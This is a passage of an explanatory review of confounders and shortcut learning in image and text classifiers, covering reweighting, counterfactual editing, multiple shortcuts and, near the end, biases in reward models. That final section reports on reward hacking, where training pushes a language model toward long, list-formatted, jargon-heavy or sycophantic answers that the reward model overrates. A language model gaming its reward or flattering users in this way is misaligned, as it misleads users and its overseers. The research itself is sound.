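| 1% | 0.95 | 0.728 | 0.744 | 0.761 | 0.762 | 0.738 | 0.756 | 0.747 |
| Average | | 0.789 | 0.807 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.798 | 0.815 | 0.817 |

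With all labels available, raising the bias level from 0.5 to 0.95 lowered the classifier's AUC by 0.096. The best of the six methods recovered 0.025 of that, about a quarter. Ibrahim and colleagues state that generated images helped at every bias level, but a few results were worse than with no added images, most clearly causal sampling at a bias level of 0.9 with all labels available.

The largest gain in the table, from 0.783 to 0.872, was at a bias level of 0.5, where there was no link to remove. The improvement with few labels therefore cannot all come from removing the confounder, and some of it probably comes from having more labelled images.

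Causal and undirected conditioning were within 0.002 of each other on these averages, and both beat deterministic conditioning by 0.015 to 0.019. So it helped to know which variables go together, but knowing which one causes the other made almost no difference. One possible reason is that sex was not in the graph. The researchers gave it to all three generators as a separate input, so each could set it directly.

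Edited images looked more realistic and tended to give better results with full labels, while sampled images were more varied and did better when labels were scarce.

At a bias level of 1, every man was healthy and every woman had an effusion. The AUC was 0.503 without added images, 0.511 to 0.518 with sampled ones and 0.527 with causal counterfactuals, so the classifiers did little better than guessing. The generators' training data included no men with effusions, and nothing in it distinguished signs of disease from signs of being female. Selecting and reweighting cannot supply examples of a missing group, and a generator trained on the same data apparently cannot do so reliably either.

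### When the causal direction matters

The direction did matter for age, which nobody had tried to balance. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the classifiers on MIMIC, another collection of X-rays, and compared the AUCs of the age groups with the best and worst results. For this test, the generators had 10% of the labels.

| Added images | Deterministic | Undirected | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.052 |
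| Counterfactual | 0.062 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

Without added images, the gap was 0.087. All methods narrowed it, but undirected conditioning narrowed it least. When this generator makes a patient look healthy, it also tends to make the patient look younger, and when it adds an effusion, it tends to make the patient look older. The generated images therefore strengthen the existing association between age and disease while the developer is trying to remove the one between sex and disease.

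Deterministic conditioning did about as well as causal conditioning here, since both leave age unchanged when the effusion changes. The causal method should also adjust the lung volume, so it is worth using when the graph is right and the changed variable has both causes and effects in it. If the graph is uncertain, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest one of the two simpler methods. Of these, deterministic conditioning looks safer given the results for age, even though it can produce implausible combinations.

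### Rewriting sentences with a language model

For text, a prompt can replace a graph. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used a language model to edit SNLI, the sentence pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had people edit by hand. A small network given only the second sentence of each original pair was again far more accurate than guessing, at 61.6%.

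The first step was to find out which phrases made this possible. Román Jaimes scored each pair of adjacent words w for each label l by

log(count of w with l) × log(P(l | w) / P(l)).

The second factor is large when the word pair makes the label much more likely than usual. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction, so its score is about ln 1,784 × ln 3, or 8.2. An older version of the score uses the raw count instead of its logarithm. That version ranked "in the" first, although only 42% of the sentences with that phrase are contradictions.

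Román Jaimes then sampled examples containing the highest-scoring word pairs and had GPT-5 mini edit only the first sentence until the label changed. In one example, the first sentence describes two boys jumping on a trampoline and the second is "The boys are outside." The model added "inside" to the first sentence, which changed the label to contradiction. The suspicious phrase now appears with different labels, like the word "horror" in the hand-edited reviews. GPT-5 mini and a second language model checked every edit, and Román Jaimes discarded any that failed either check.

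The network then received further training on 14,631 original examples, their edited versions, and an equal number of randomly chosen SNLI examples, redrawn in every pass. The share of pairs for which it classified both versions correctly rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell slightly, from 89.4% to 88.4%. Without the random examples, it fell to 84.1%.

The 81.0% comes from a test set of 468 pairs that the same procedure produced, so it mainly measures resistance to the listed phrases when this language model does the editing. The score can only find adjacent words, so it would miss a shortcut based on sentence length or on words that the two sentences share. Some edits might create a shortcut of that kind. To make "A tall human standing" follow from a first sentence about a man, the model added "tall" to the first sentence. If many edits copy words from the second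 sentence in this way, shared words become a sign that the second sentence follows from the first.

### What a generator learns from confounded data

Researchers had to name the frames, sex and the listed phrases before they could generate useful examples. A pasting rule varies the artefact it pastes, a conditional generator varies the factors in its labels or graph, and a language model varies what the prompt asks for. Other factors may keep the relation to the label that they have in the generator's training data.

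Suppose a developer trains a generator on the X-rays from the two hospitals and gives it each patient's diagnosis and sex, but not the hospital. If the developer asks for sick men, about 80% of the generated images will show traces of hospital A's scanner, because 80% of the sick patients in the training data were X-rayed there. The developer adds 2,000 generated images, half of sick patients and half of healthy ones, with equal numbers of men and women in each half, so sex doesn't predict the diagnosis among the new images. But the hospital rule is still right for 80% of all the images (3,200 of 4,000).

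Editing could get around this if the generator removed only the disease from an X-ray taken at A and left the scanner's traces untouched. The result would be a healthy patient at A, one of the rare groups, and as with the hand-edited reviews, nobody would have to know that the hospital was a confounder. But the generator has to learn what distinguishes sick from healthy patients, and in its training data the scanner is part of that difference. It may therefore replace the scanner's traces along with the disease, producing another healthy patient who appears to come from B.

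The developer can avoid this by recording the hospital and giving it to the generator as an input. Papanastasiou, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *Confounder-aware foundation modeling for accurate phenotype profiling in cell imaging*, using more than 13 million microscope images of cells treated with 107,289 chemical compounds. They gave their generator the compound and three experimental conditions, which were the laboratory, batch and plate position. They then generated images for each compound under up to 100 combinations of these conditions, so that the conditions could not account for differences between compounds.

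For compounds the generator had not seen in training, these images predicted which molecules a compound acts on with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for images from a similar generator that was not given the laboratory conditions. For predicting how the compound acts, the AUC was 0.65 with the conditions and 0.66 without them, so including them did not help. The researchers could correct only for conditions recorded in the dataset, and they say future models should also include compound concentration.

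### Intervening on the core feature

Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, analyse which edits can remove a confounder in principle. They measure confounding between the core feature Z₀ and another factor Zᵢ as twice their mutual information,

2 × Σ P(z₀, zᵢ) log [P(z₀, zᵢ) / (P(z₀) P(zᵢ))],

which is zero only if the two are independent. If the diagnosis stands for the core feature in the two-hospital data, the result is about 0.56 bits. In their causal graph, where hidden common causes link the core feature to the other factors, it becomes zero if the generator sets the core feature independently of its usual causes. Setting all the confounders independently has the same effect. Cutting images into patches and recombining them does not, because each patch keeps its original combination of, for example, digit and colour.

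The result holds for the generated images, but mixing them with the originals can bring back some of the correlation. Adding 500 generated X-rays to each of the four hospital groups would give 1,300 in each large group and 700 in each small one, so the hospital rule would still be right 65% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore reversed the original proportions instead of generating equal numbers.

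Reddy and colleagues recommend changing only the core feature, because this takes one intervention and doesn't require listing everything else in the image. They tested this on three sets of handwritten digits in which colours or textures matched the digit in about 95% of the training images. In the test images, the digit and these factors were unrelated.

| Method | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds |
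|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.8% | 50.1% | 41.8% |
| Repeating the unconfounded images | 75.4% | 57.4% | 45.5% |
| Recombining patches of images | 43.7% | 32.0% | 16.6% |
| Changing the digit, adversarial generator | 61.3% | 41.0% | 17.5% |
| Changing the digit, diffusion generator | 80.3% | 73.8% | 62.7% |

The two generators in the last rows perform the same intervention. One improved accuracy considerably, while the other lowered it below that of ordinary training, so choosing the right intervention is not enough.

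The diffusion generator's success also depended on how its training data was selected. Reddy and colleagues trained their conditional generators only on the unconfounded part of the data, because such generators need unconfounded examples to learn how to change one factor without changing the others. Finding those examples requires knowing which colour usually goes with which digit, even though the edit itself can be made without identifying the confounder.

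### Guessing how an example came about

Naming the confounder is still not enough if the generator, or a human editor, misjudges its current value. The three-step procedure begins by inferring an example's hidden causes, and often several explanations fit. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) uses the term "context-guessing machine" for an editor that considers only the most likely explanation.

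Their example is a classifier that should predict whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer likes the product. Half the reviewers like it. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward and write positively if they like the product and negatively if they dislike it. The rest are sarcastic and write positively about a product they dislike and neutrally about one they like.

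A useful review in a positive tone could come from a straightforward reviewer who likes the product (probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45) or a sarcastic one who dislikes it (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). The first explanation is nine times as likely, so the editor writes the negative review that a straightforward reviewer would have written after disliking the product, and labels it "helpful". But a sarcastic reviewer who had liked the product would have written a neutral review. The editor never writes that version, so the added examples do not teach the classifier to treat neutral and positive reviews alike.

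Mouli and colleagues prove that wherever a confounder Z influences the input X, the edits of a context-guessing machine do not, in general, make a model's internal representation insensitive to Z. In the first of the proof's two parts, they show that considering only one explanation can rule out some edits but never adds any, so the model has to treat alike, at most, the examples that a complete set of edits would connect.

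The second part is a case in which the guessing editor misses something. Let

X = Z + 2U,

where Z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and U is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If X is 1, either Z is 1 and U is 0, or Z is −1 and U is 1. The second explanation is twice as likely. Changing Z while keeping U turns X into −1 under the first explanation and into 3 under the second. Applying both explanations to every value of X links −3, −1, 1 and 3 in one chain, so the model has to treat all four alike. An editor who follows only the likelier explanation links 1 with 3 and −1 with −3. The model can still react differently to the two pairs, and this difference depends partly on Z.

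The words "in general" allow for exceptions. If every input has only one possible explanation, guessing the most likely one does no harm. The paper contains no experiment, so it does not show how much the missing edits reduce accuracy in practice. Mouli and colleagues propose generating edits for all the likely explanations, for instance by drawing explanations at random according to their probability or by suggesting several to human editors. The developer then needs a list of explanations and at least a rough idea of their probabilities.

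### Do large pretrained editors need less information?

Much of the difficulty comes from training the generator on a single confounded dataset. Large pretrained editors are trained on far more varied data. An image model pretrained on millions of photographs that include glasses does not need thousands of labelled faces to add a pair, and it is less likely to associate glasses with men. Román Jaimes's work supports this for text, since GPT-5 mini edited the sentences from written instructions alone. It is only indirect evidence for images, where changing one feature without altering others may be harder.

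A pretrained editor still needs four pieces of information:

- the factor to change, and the values it should take
- what has to stay the same
- the label that the edited example should have
- how many examples to add to each group.

The instruction "show this patient without the effusion" doesn't specify most of this. The editor could keep the lung compressed, expand it, or make the patient look younger. The developer has to decide which of these is right before anyone can check whether the editor did it.

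Confounders specific to one dataset are even harder to handle. A general image model has probably never learned how the scanner at hospital A affects an X-ray, so the developer would have to supply examples from each hospital. That again requires knowing that the hospital matters and having records of which hospital each image came from. The model's pretraining data can also contain associations, such as one between age and illness, that could enter the edited images as they can with undirected conditioning.

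A developer could instead ask the editor to vary everything irrelevant to the diagnosis. What gets varied would then depend on what the editor classifies as irrelevant rather than on the developer's list, and any confounder that the editor fails to detect or misclassifies as a sign of disease would remain in the data.

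## When only some of the confounders are covered

Coverage, the set of confounders that the balancing or the edits neutralise, is often smaller than the set of confounders in the data. Suppose both hospitals also have a portable scanner for patients too weak to leave their beds. At each hospital, staff use it for 70% of the sick patients and 30% of the healthy ones. A developer who knows only about the hospital confounder matches on hospital and again keeps 800 X-rays.

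| | Portable scanner | Fixed scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 280 | 120 |
| Healthy | 120 | 280 |

After matching, the hospital rule is right only half the time. But a rule that labels everyone imaged on the portable scanner as sick is still right for 560 of the 800 patients, or 70%. In the experiment by Schrouff and colleagues, the green cross likewise remained a shortcut after they balanced the coloured strip.

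Whether this does harm depends on how reliable the core feature is, as with the faulty hospital records. The shadow on the lung is right 75% of the time, so it is still a better cue than the scanner, but it would be a worse one if it were right only 65% of the time.

If the developer had known that the scanner mattered, they could have included it in the matching without losing any data. Matching on both hospital and scanner gives 60 pairs on the portable scanner and 140 on the fixed one at A, and 140 on the portable and 60 on the fixed at B, for a total of 800 X-rays, as before.

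### Fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

When Li and colleagues introduced UrbanCars in 2022, most benchmarks contained a single known shortcut. UrbanCars has two, so the researchers could balance one and see how models used the other. They reported how far accuracy fell below the average when the background, the object or both did not match the car. The table converts these differences into accuracies. In it, "worst-group loss" means training that concentrates on the group with the highest error.

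| Training | Data like the training data | Only background mismatched | Only object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Subsampling by background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Subsampling by object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Subsampling by both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Worst-group loss, background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
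| Worst-group loss, object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Worst-group loss, both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Balancing the background solved the background problem, but accuracy on cars with a mismatched object fell from 86.4% to 56.2%. Balancing the object caused an even larger drop, from 82.3% to 32.9%, on cars with a mismatched background, and accuracy on images with both mismatches barely improved. Li and colleagues named this the Whac-A-Mole dilemma, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

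Subsampling by one shortcut also shrinks the training set from 8,000 images to 800, which could lower accuracy by itself. Training with the worst-group loss uses all the images and shows the same pattern, so the smaller dataset cannot be the whole explanation. Dataset size does explain why subsampling by both shortcuts performs poorly. Only 10 of the 4,000 images of each car type have two mismatches, so cutting all eight groups to 10 images each leaves 80 images.

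Some methods need no record of the shortcut because they infer it from the mistakes of a briefly trained model. These methods also shifted reliance from one shortcut to another. After one pass through the data, the ordinary model's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After a second pass, both figures were about 71%. One of these methods, EIIL, increased the accuracy lost to a mismatched object from 11.2 to 24.7 points when it used the first-pass model, and the accuracy lost to a mismatched background from 15.3 to 21.5 points when it used the second-pass model.

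The evidence from real photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on images with altered textures. Adding a watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 before retraining. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images. Over all 1,000 classes, the accuracy lost to the watermark rose by only half a point, from 25.4 to 25.9.

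Their own remedy trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit and one for unedited images. Another classifier predicts which kind of change a test image shows and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, accuracy stayed within six points of the 96.7% average even when both cues were mismatched. The method needs a suitable edit for every shortcut, so the developer still has to know the shortcuts.

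### Seven confounders in one image

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, tested the same problem with more confounders. Each image in their Biased MNIST dataset is a grid of nine cells with a handwritten digit in one of them. Seven factors go along with the digit:

- its colour and its position
- the background colour
- the shape and colour of distracting objects in the other cells
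- the pattern and colour of a texture.

Every factor has ten possible values, and each digit has a typical value that appears in 70% of its training images. In the test images, all ten values are equally common.

The researchers gave each method the records of one factor at a time and hid the other six. Upweighting the rare groups and using the worst-group loss both made the network rely less on the recorded factor, but it still relied heavily on the hidden ones. Average accuracy was 30.1% with upweighting and 27.2% with the worst-group loss, compared with 42.0% for ordinary training. On CelebA, where the only recorded confounder is gender, the same two methods raised the average accuracy across groups from 80.3% to 87.4% and 88.5%, respectively.

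Besides hidden factors, a small effective sample size may contribute to the low accuracy. Making all ten values of one factor count equally gives each rare example 21 times the weight of a common one, which reduces the effective sample size to 37% of the data.

Giving the methods information about more factors did not help. The researchers added the factors one by one until all seven were known. Every method that used this information performed worse than ordinary training throughout, and most got worse as factors were added. Ten digits and seven factors with ten values each make 100 million possible combinations, but the digit collection behind the dataset has only 60,000 training images. Nearly all the groups defined by these combinations are therefore empty, and reweighting cannot add examples to them.

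Shrestha and colleagues saw similar failures on GQA-OOD, a benchmark of questions about photographs. With two groups, models trained with the worst-group loss scored 46.9%, slightly better than the 44.8% from ordinary training. With 133,328 groups, they scored 19.4%. These figures come from single runs.

The list of relevant confounders can also change with the model. The networks trained on Biased MNIST hardly used the digit's position, even though it predicted the digit as well as the other factors did. When the researchers added layers that give a network coordinates, accuracy on digits in their usual position was 11 to 26 points higher than on digits elsewhere, compared with 2 to 9 points before. A developer who has left out a harmless factor should therefore check it again after changing the architecture.

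### How the cues add up

Alavi's single-author preprint offers a theory of when covering one shortcut makes a model worse. Alavi discloses using AI tools to develop the theory, draft the proofs, design and program the experiments, and interpret the results. The theory applies to linear models, which add up weighted features, and assumes that the cues are independent of each other among examples with the same label.

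Each cue has a salience, the log-odds that it agrees with the label:

s = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of training examples in which it agrees. A cue that agrees 90% of the time makes the label it points to nine times as likely as the other, so its salience is ln 9, or 2.20. The odds of independent cues multiply, which means that their logarithms add up. For examples in which the core feature is right, the margin is

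core salience + saliences of uncovered shortcuts that match the label − saliences of uncovered shortcuts that are reversed.

The model classifies a group correctly if the group's margin is above zero. Covered shortcuts add nothing to the margin, because they agree with the label half the time and so have log-odds of ln 1 = 0.

Suppose the core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, the first shortcut 95% and the second 92%. Their saliences are 2.20, 2.94 and 2.44.

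| Group | Nothing covered | First covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut reversed | 7.58 | 4.64 | 2.20 |
| Only the first reversed | 1.70 | 4.64 | 2.20 |
| Only the second reversed | 2.70 | −0.25 | 2.20 |
| Both reversed | −3.19 | −0.25 | 2.20 |

In the third group, the first shortcut matches the label and helps the core feature outweigh the second shortcut. Covering the first shortcut lowers the margin from 2.70 to −0.25. In general, covering a shortcut that matches the label stops the model from classifying a group correctly if the group's margin was positive but no larger than that shortcut's salience.

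Alavi proves that the worst margin always rises with coverage, so worst-group accuracy cannot fall. In this example the worst margin rises from −3.19 to −0.25, which is still a failure, and the model now gets two groups wrong instead of one. If neither shortcut is related to the label in deployment, covering only the first lowers accuracy from 70% to 50%, while covering both raises it to 90%.

Partial coverage is enough if the core feature's salience exceeds the combined salience of the uncovered shortcuts. The developer can cover the most salient shortcuts first and stop when this condition holds. In the hospital example, the shadow has a salience of 1.10 and the scanner 0.85, so matching on the hospital alone is enough. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal* likewise proposes identifying the relevant shortcuts, then using them to build a robust model.

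Real cues are rarely independent. If most of the portable scanners were at hospital A, scanner and hospital would carry some of the same information, and adding their saliences would overstate their combined influence. The arithmetic also applies beyond images. A reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, can show the same effect if the developer corrects for one irrelevant cue and leaves another.

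### What false accepts do

Covering a shortcut with edited examples requires a validator, a person or model that checks whether each example's label is still correct after the edit. A false accept occurs when the validator passes an example whose label is now wrong. For example, an editor that replaces the background behind a landbird might also turn the bird into a waterbird, and the validator might pass the image with the label "landbird". Each false accept makes the core feature agree with the label less often.

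If δ is the share of false accepts among the accepted edits, every group stays correct as long as δ is below

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1),

where p is the core feature's agreement with the label, R is the sum of the uncovered saliences, and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)) converts this sum back into a probability. The formula assumes that all the training examples are accepted edits and that false accepts are equally likely for all of them.

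If the core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and every shortcut is covered, R is 0 and σ(R) is 0.5, so the tolerance is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. With one uncovered shortcut that agrees with the label 80% of the time, the tolerance falls to 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. At that tolerance, the core feature's agreement with the label is 0.90 × 0.875 + 0.10 × 0.125 = 0.80, the same as the shortcut's. A second uncovered shortcut that agrees with the label 60% of the time reduces the tolerance to about 0.054.

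Unequal classes also reduce the tolerance, because they push the model toward the more common label. If only one patient in five is sick, the tolerance at full coverage falls from 0.5 to 0.125, the same effect as leaving a shortcut of 0.80 uncovered.

A model that fits its training data perfectly can be far more fragile. Suppose the core feature and an uncovered shortcut both predict the label correctly in every real training example. A false accept reverses the core feature but not the shortcut, which becomes the only cue that is always correct. In Alavi's simulation, one false accept among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Penalising large weights prevents this collapse, and a single real example in which the shortcut is wrong restores some weight to the core feature.

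### The PEEL procedure

Alavi turns the theory into a procedure called PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn):

1. Propose a list of edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark, apply them to held-out images, and have a validator filter the results.
2. Measure how much each type of edit changes the model's margin. Keep the types that change it more than harmless edits such as flipping the image do.
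3. Audit a random sample of 50 accepted edits of each remaining type. Discard the type if its false-accept rate could plausibly exceed 15%.
4. Retrain on edited images, with a penalty if the prediction changes between an image and its edited copy. Repeat until no new edit stands out.

Counting changed predictions in the second step fails when shortcuts are redundant, because the other shortcuts keep the prediction the same when an edit changes one of them. In an experiment with eight shortcuts, a test that counted changed predictions found none of them in three of five runs. The test based on margins found all eight in all five runs.

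The procedure also produces an upper bound on the model's error for images like the accepted, correctly labelled edits. On a version of Waterbirds, the bound was valid but loose, at 7.8% to 8.9% compared with a measured error of 1.6% to 1.8%. The bound does not apply to shortcuts missing from the list of edits.

### Cats and dogs with four shortcuts

Alavi tested the theory on deep networks trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Alavi added four shortcuts to the images: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label in 95% of the training images. The edits were exact because the program that drew the shortcuts could also redraw them at random.

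Ordinary training reached 99.2% accuracy on images like the training data and 0.0% on the worst group. Using the animal alone gave an accuracy of only about 73%, which makes it much less salient than any one of the shortcuts. Covering all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, while methods that use group records reached at most 43.6%. Among 8,000 training images, the expected number with all four shortcuts reversed is 0.05, so those methods had practically no such images to reweight. Edited images can fill groups this rare if the edits are exact.

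In Alavi's experiments, networks that learned to ignore some shortcuts did not learn to ignore the rest. Alavi trained networks with all 16 possible sets of covered shortcuts and examined 512 changes in group accuracy. About 73% of the changes were statistically significant, and 97.6% of those went in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points when the newly covered shortcut matched the label and an uncovered one was reversed. With eight shortcuts, covering four lowered average accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3% on groups where only the other four were reversed.

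Two of the theory's predictions did not hold. Accuracy should not change for groups whose reversed shortcuts are already covered when the developer covers another shortcut, but it fell by 8.5 points. Alavi attributes this to images in which the animal is hard to recognise and the remaining shortcuts had supplied the right answer. Accuracy should also drop sharply once false accepts exceed the tolerance, but with full coverage it declined gradually, from 73.3% to 54.7% at a false-accept rate of 30%.

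### A watermark on Waterbirds

Another experiment used real photographs and a pretrained network, which recognises birds far better than the network trained from scratch recognised cats and dogs. Alavi rebuilt Waterbirds with two shortcuts: a background that matched the bird in 95% of images and a transparent watermark that matched it in 90%.

Covering the background reduced accuracy on birds with only a reversed watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Covering the watermark reduced accuracy on birds with only a reversed background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered, to 85.8% with the watermark covered, and to 98.2% with both covered. So the side effect also occurs in photographs, but here it is small compared with the benefit, because the model depends less on a matching shortcut when the core feature is strong.

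False accepts caused more damage. Alavi created them by pasting in a bird of the other type and keeping the old label. With only the background covered, a false-accept rate of 5% lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had predicted tolerances of 10% for this case and 50% for full coverage. Both were too high because only 21% of the birds belong to the rarer class. Correcting for the unequal classes gives 3% and 21%, which fits the results, but Alavi derived the correction after seeing the failure.

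The penalty in PEEL's last step can make false accepts more harmful, because it pushes the model toward the same prediction on two images that now show different birds. With full coverage and 10% false accepts, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it. Without the audit, the pasted birds entered the training data and PEEL reached 85.6% instead of 98.2%.

### Exact and generated edits

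In these experiments, PEEL started with a list of edits, but a variant proposes its own from the model's mistakes. It compares images that the model misclassifies, or barely gets right, with those the model classifies most confidently. A captioning model describes both sets, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "a forest background".

The edits were either exact or generated. Exact edits used the parts from which the benchmarks are built, such as a bird's outline and a new background. Generated edits used an image model that repainted the scene from a text instruction. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Spawrious is a set of dog pictures in which the usual locations change between training and test. Neither Spawrious nor CelebA has exact edits.

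| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Best method with group records | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5% | 89.6% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 92.2% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 89.9% | – | 42.8% |
| Spawrious, one location per breed | 55.1% | 80.1% | – | 73.2% |
| Spawrious, several locations per breed | 34.1% | 44.1% | – | 46.5% |

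With exact edits, the procedure did better than every method that used group records. This comparison favours the procedure because the edits come from the same process that created the shortcuts, and few developers have anything similar for their own data. Generated edits did better than ordinary training on five of the six benchmarks, but worse than the best method that used group records on all but the last.

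The generated edits altered the bird or car in at most 0.3% of the edited training images. The larger problem was that many edits left the shortcut unchanged. On the bird and car benchmarks, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true background, though these figures somewhat understate the editor's success because not every instruction asked for a different background. The editor also almost never managed to add or remove a watermark.

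Suppose a background matches the label in 95% of images, and the developer asks the editor to reverse it in half of the images, which would make it useless as a cue if every edit worked. If only 30% of these edits work, the background changes in 15% of all images and still matches the label in 81.5%. Its salience falls from 2.94 to 1.48 instead of to zero, but the developer's records would list the background as covered.

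The low rate of damage depended on a mask that kept the editor away from the object. Without a mask, the editor InstructPix2Pix altered the object in 75% to 81% of its edits. When a vision-language model was used as the validator, 38% to 81% of the edits it accepted had an altered object. In another test, Alavi trained a network to generate edits that would change the classifier's prediction, with the image model CLIP as the validator. CLIP accepted 79% of the edits that altered the animal in the CIFAR images and 92% of those that altered the bird in the Waterbirds images. CLIP is also biased here, with a worst-group accuracy of 73.6% on Waterbirds with the watermark when used as a classifier without further training.

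Alavi had set targets for the procedure before running it, and it missed several. Generated edits were supposed to outperform the best method without group records on at least three of five datasets, but did so on two. The procedure named the true shortcut on two of five datasets under the strict scoring rule, and on four under a more lenient rule that also counts plurals such as "watermarks". The statistical test meant to filter out wrong hypotheses rejected none of the 89 it was applied to in the first round. It also confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, which only swapped one background for another of the same type or moved the watermark. Alavi fixed the test by adding such placebos to the comparison, but did so after seeing the results, and the fix did not change which edits the procedure finally chose.

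On text, the procedure missed the shortcut. Alavi trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words but often differ in meaning. Ordinary training reached 59.0%, and rewriting examples based on hypotheses drawn from mistakes reached 62.8%. Those hypotheses were mostly about style, and none were about shared words. Applying all 12 available kinds of rewrite without choosing among them worked slightly better, at 64.7%. A method in which Alavi specified the shared-word bias in advance reached 69.8%.

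## Removing a known bias from a reward model

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer to train on, so developers train a reward model to score answers and use the scores to train the language model. The reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, and it can pick up shortcuts from those choices, just as an X-ray classifier can from its labels. Some of these shortcuts, such as a preference for long answers, are well known, so a developer can identify them in advance.

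### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ, as before, converts log-odds into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

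In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 answer pairs from Skywork, a collection of preference data behind many open reward models. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, people chose the list 65.5% of the time. A reward model whose only input was the formatting would learn to give lists a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points. Alavi's rule adds up these same log-odds across several shortcuts.

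Some of that bonus may be deserved, because a list can make instructions easier to follow. Unlike the hospital in the X-ray example, length and formatting can be part of what makes an answer good. Long answers are often more complete, and technical terms can be more precise. The developer wants to remove only the part of the preference that quality does not justify, but the data do not separate that part from the rest.

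Training the language model then amplifies any bias left in the reward model. Developers usually penalise the language model, with strength β, for moving away from its original behaviour. If this training works perfectly, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the total to 1. Suppose lists and prose are equally good for some prompt, the original model writes a list 20% of the time, and β is 0.2. The bonus of 0.64 multiplies the odds of a list by e^3.2, or about 25, so the trained model writes a list 86% of the time. A classifier with a shortcut is wrong only on the cases it happens to receive, whereas training moves a language model towards the answers that the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking.

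### Five biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features that reward models may overrate:

- length
- structure, meaning lists instead of prose
- jargon
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many general claims instead of a few specific ones.

To isolate each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any traces of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these required knowledge of language-technology research.

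They measured skew, the share of pairs in which the model prefers the answer with the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the model disagrees with the human majority. A model can have the same skew as the human judges and still be miscalibrated. For example, both might prefer the flattering answer in half of the pairs, but in different halves.

Four reward models trained on Skywork preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs on average, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models were as skewed as people on structure and slightly less skewed on sycophancy. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs.

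Three commercial language models preferred the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time when asked to choose between the answers directly, while people preferred it about half the time. A developer who uses a language model to validate edited answers may therefore introduce a bias that the reward model did not have.

### Adding the bias to the losing answer

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the answer people had rejected. They left the preferred answer unchanged and kept it as the winner. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary examples. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

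| Feature | Skew | Miscalibration | 95% confidence interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

The average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of how well reward models rank answers, hardly changed.

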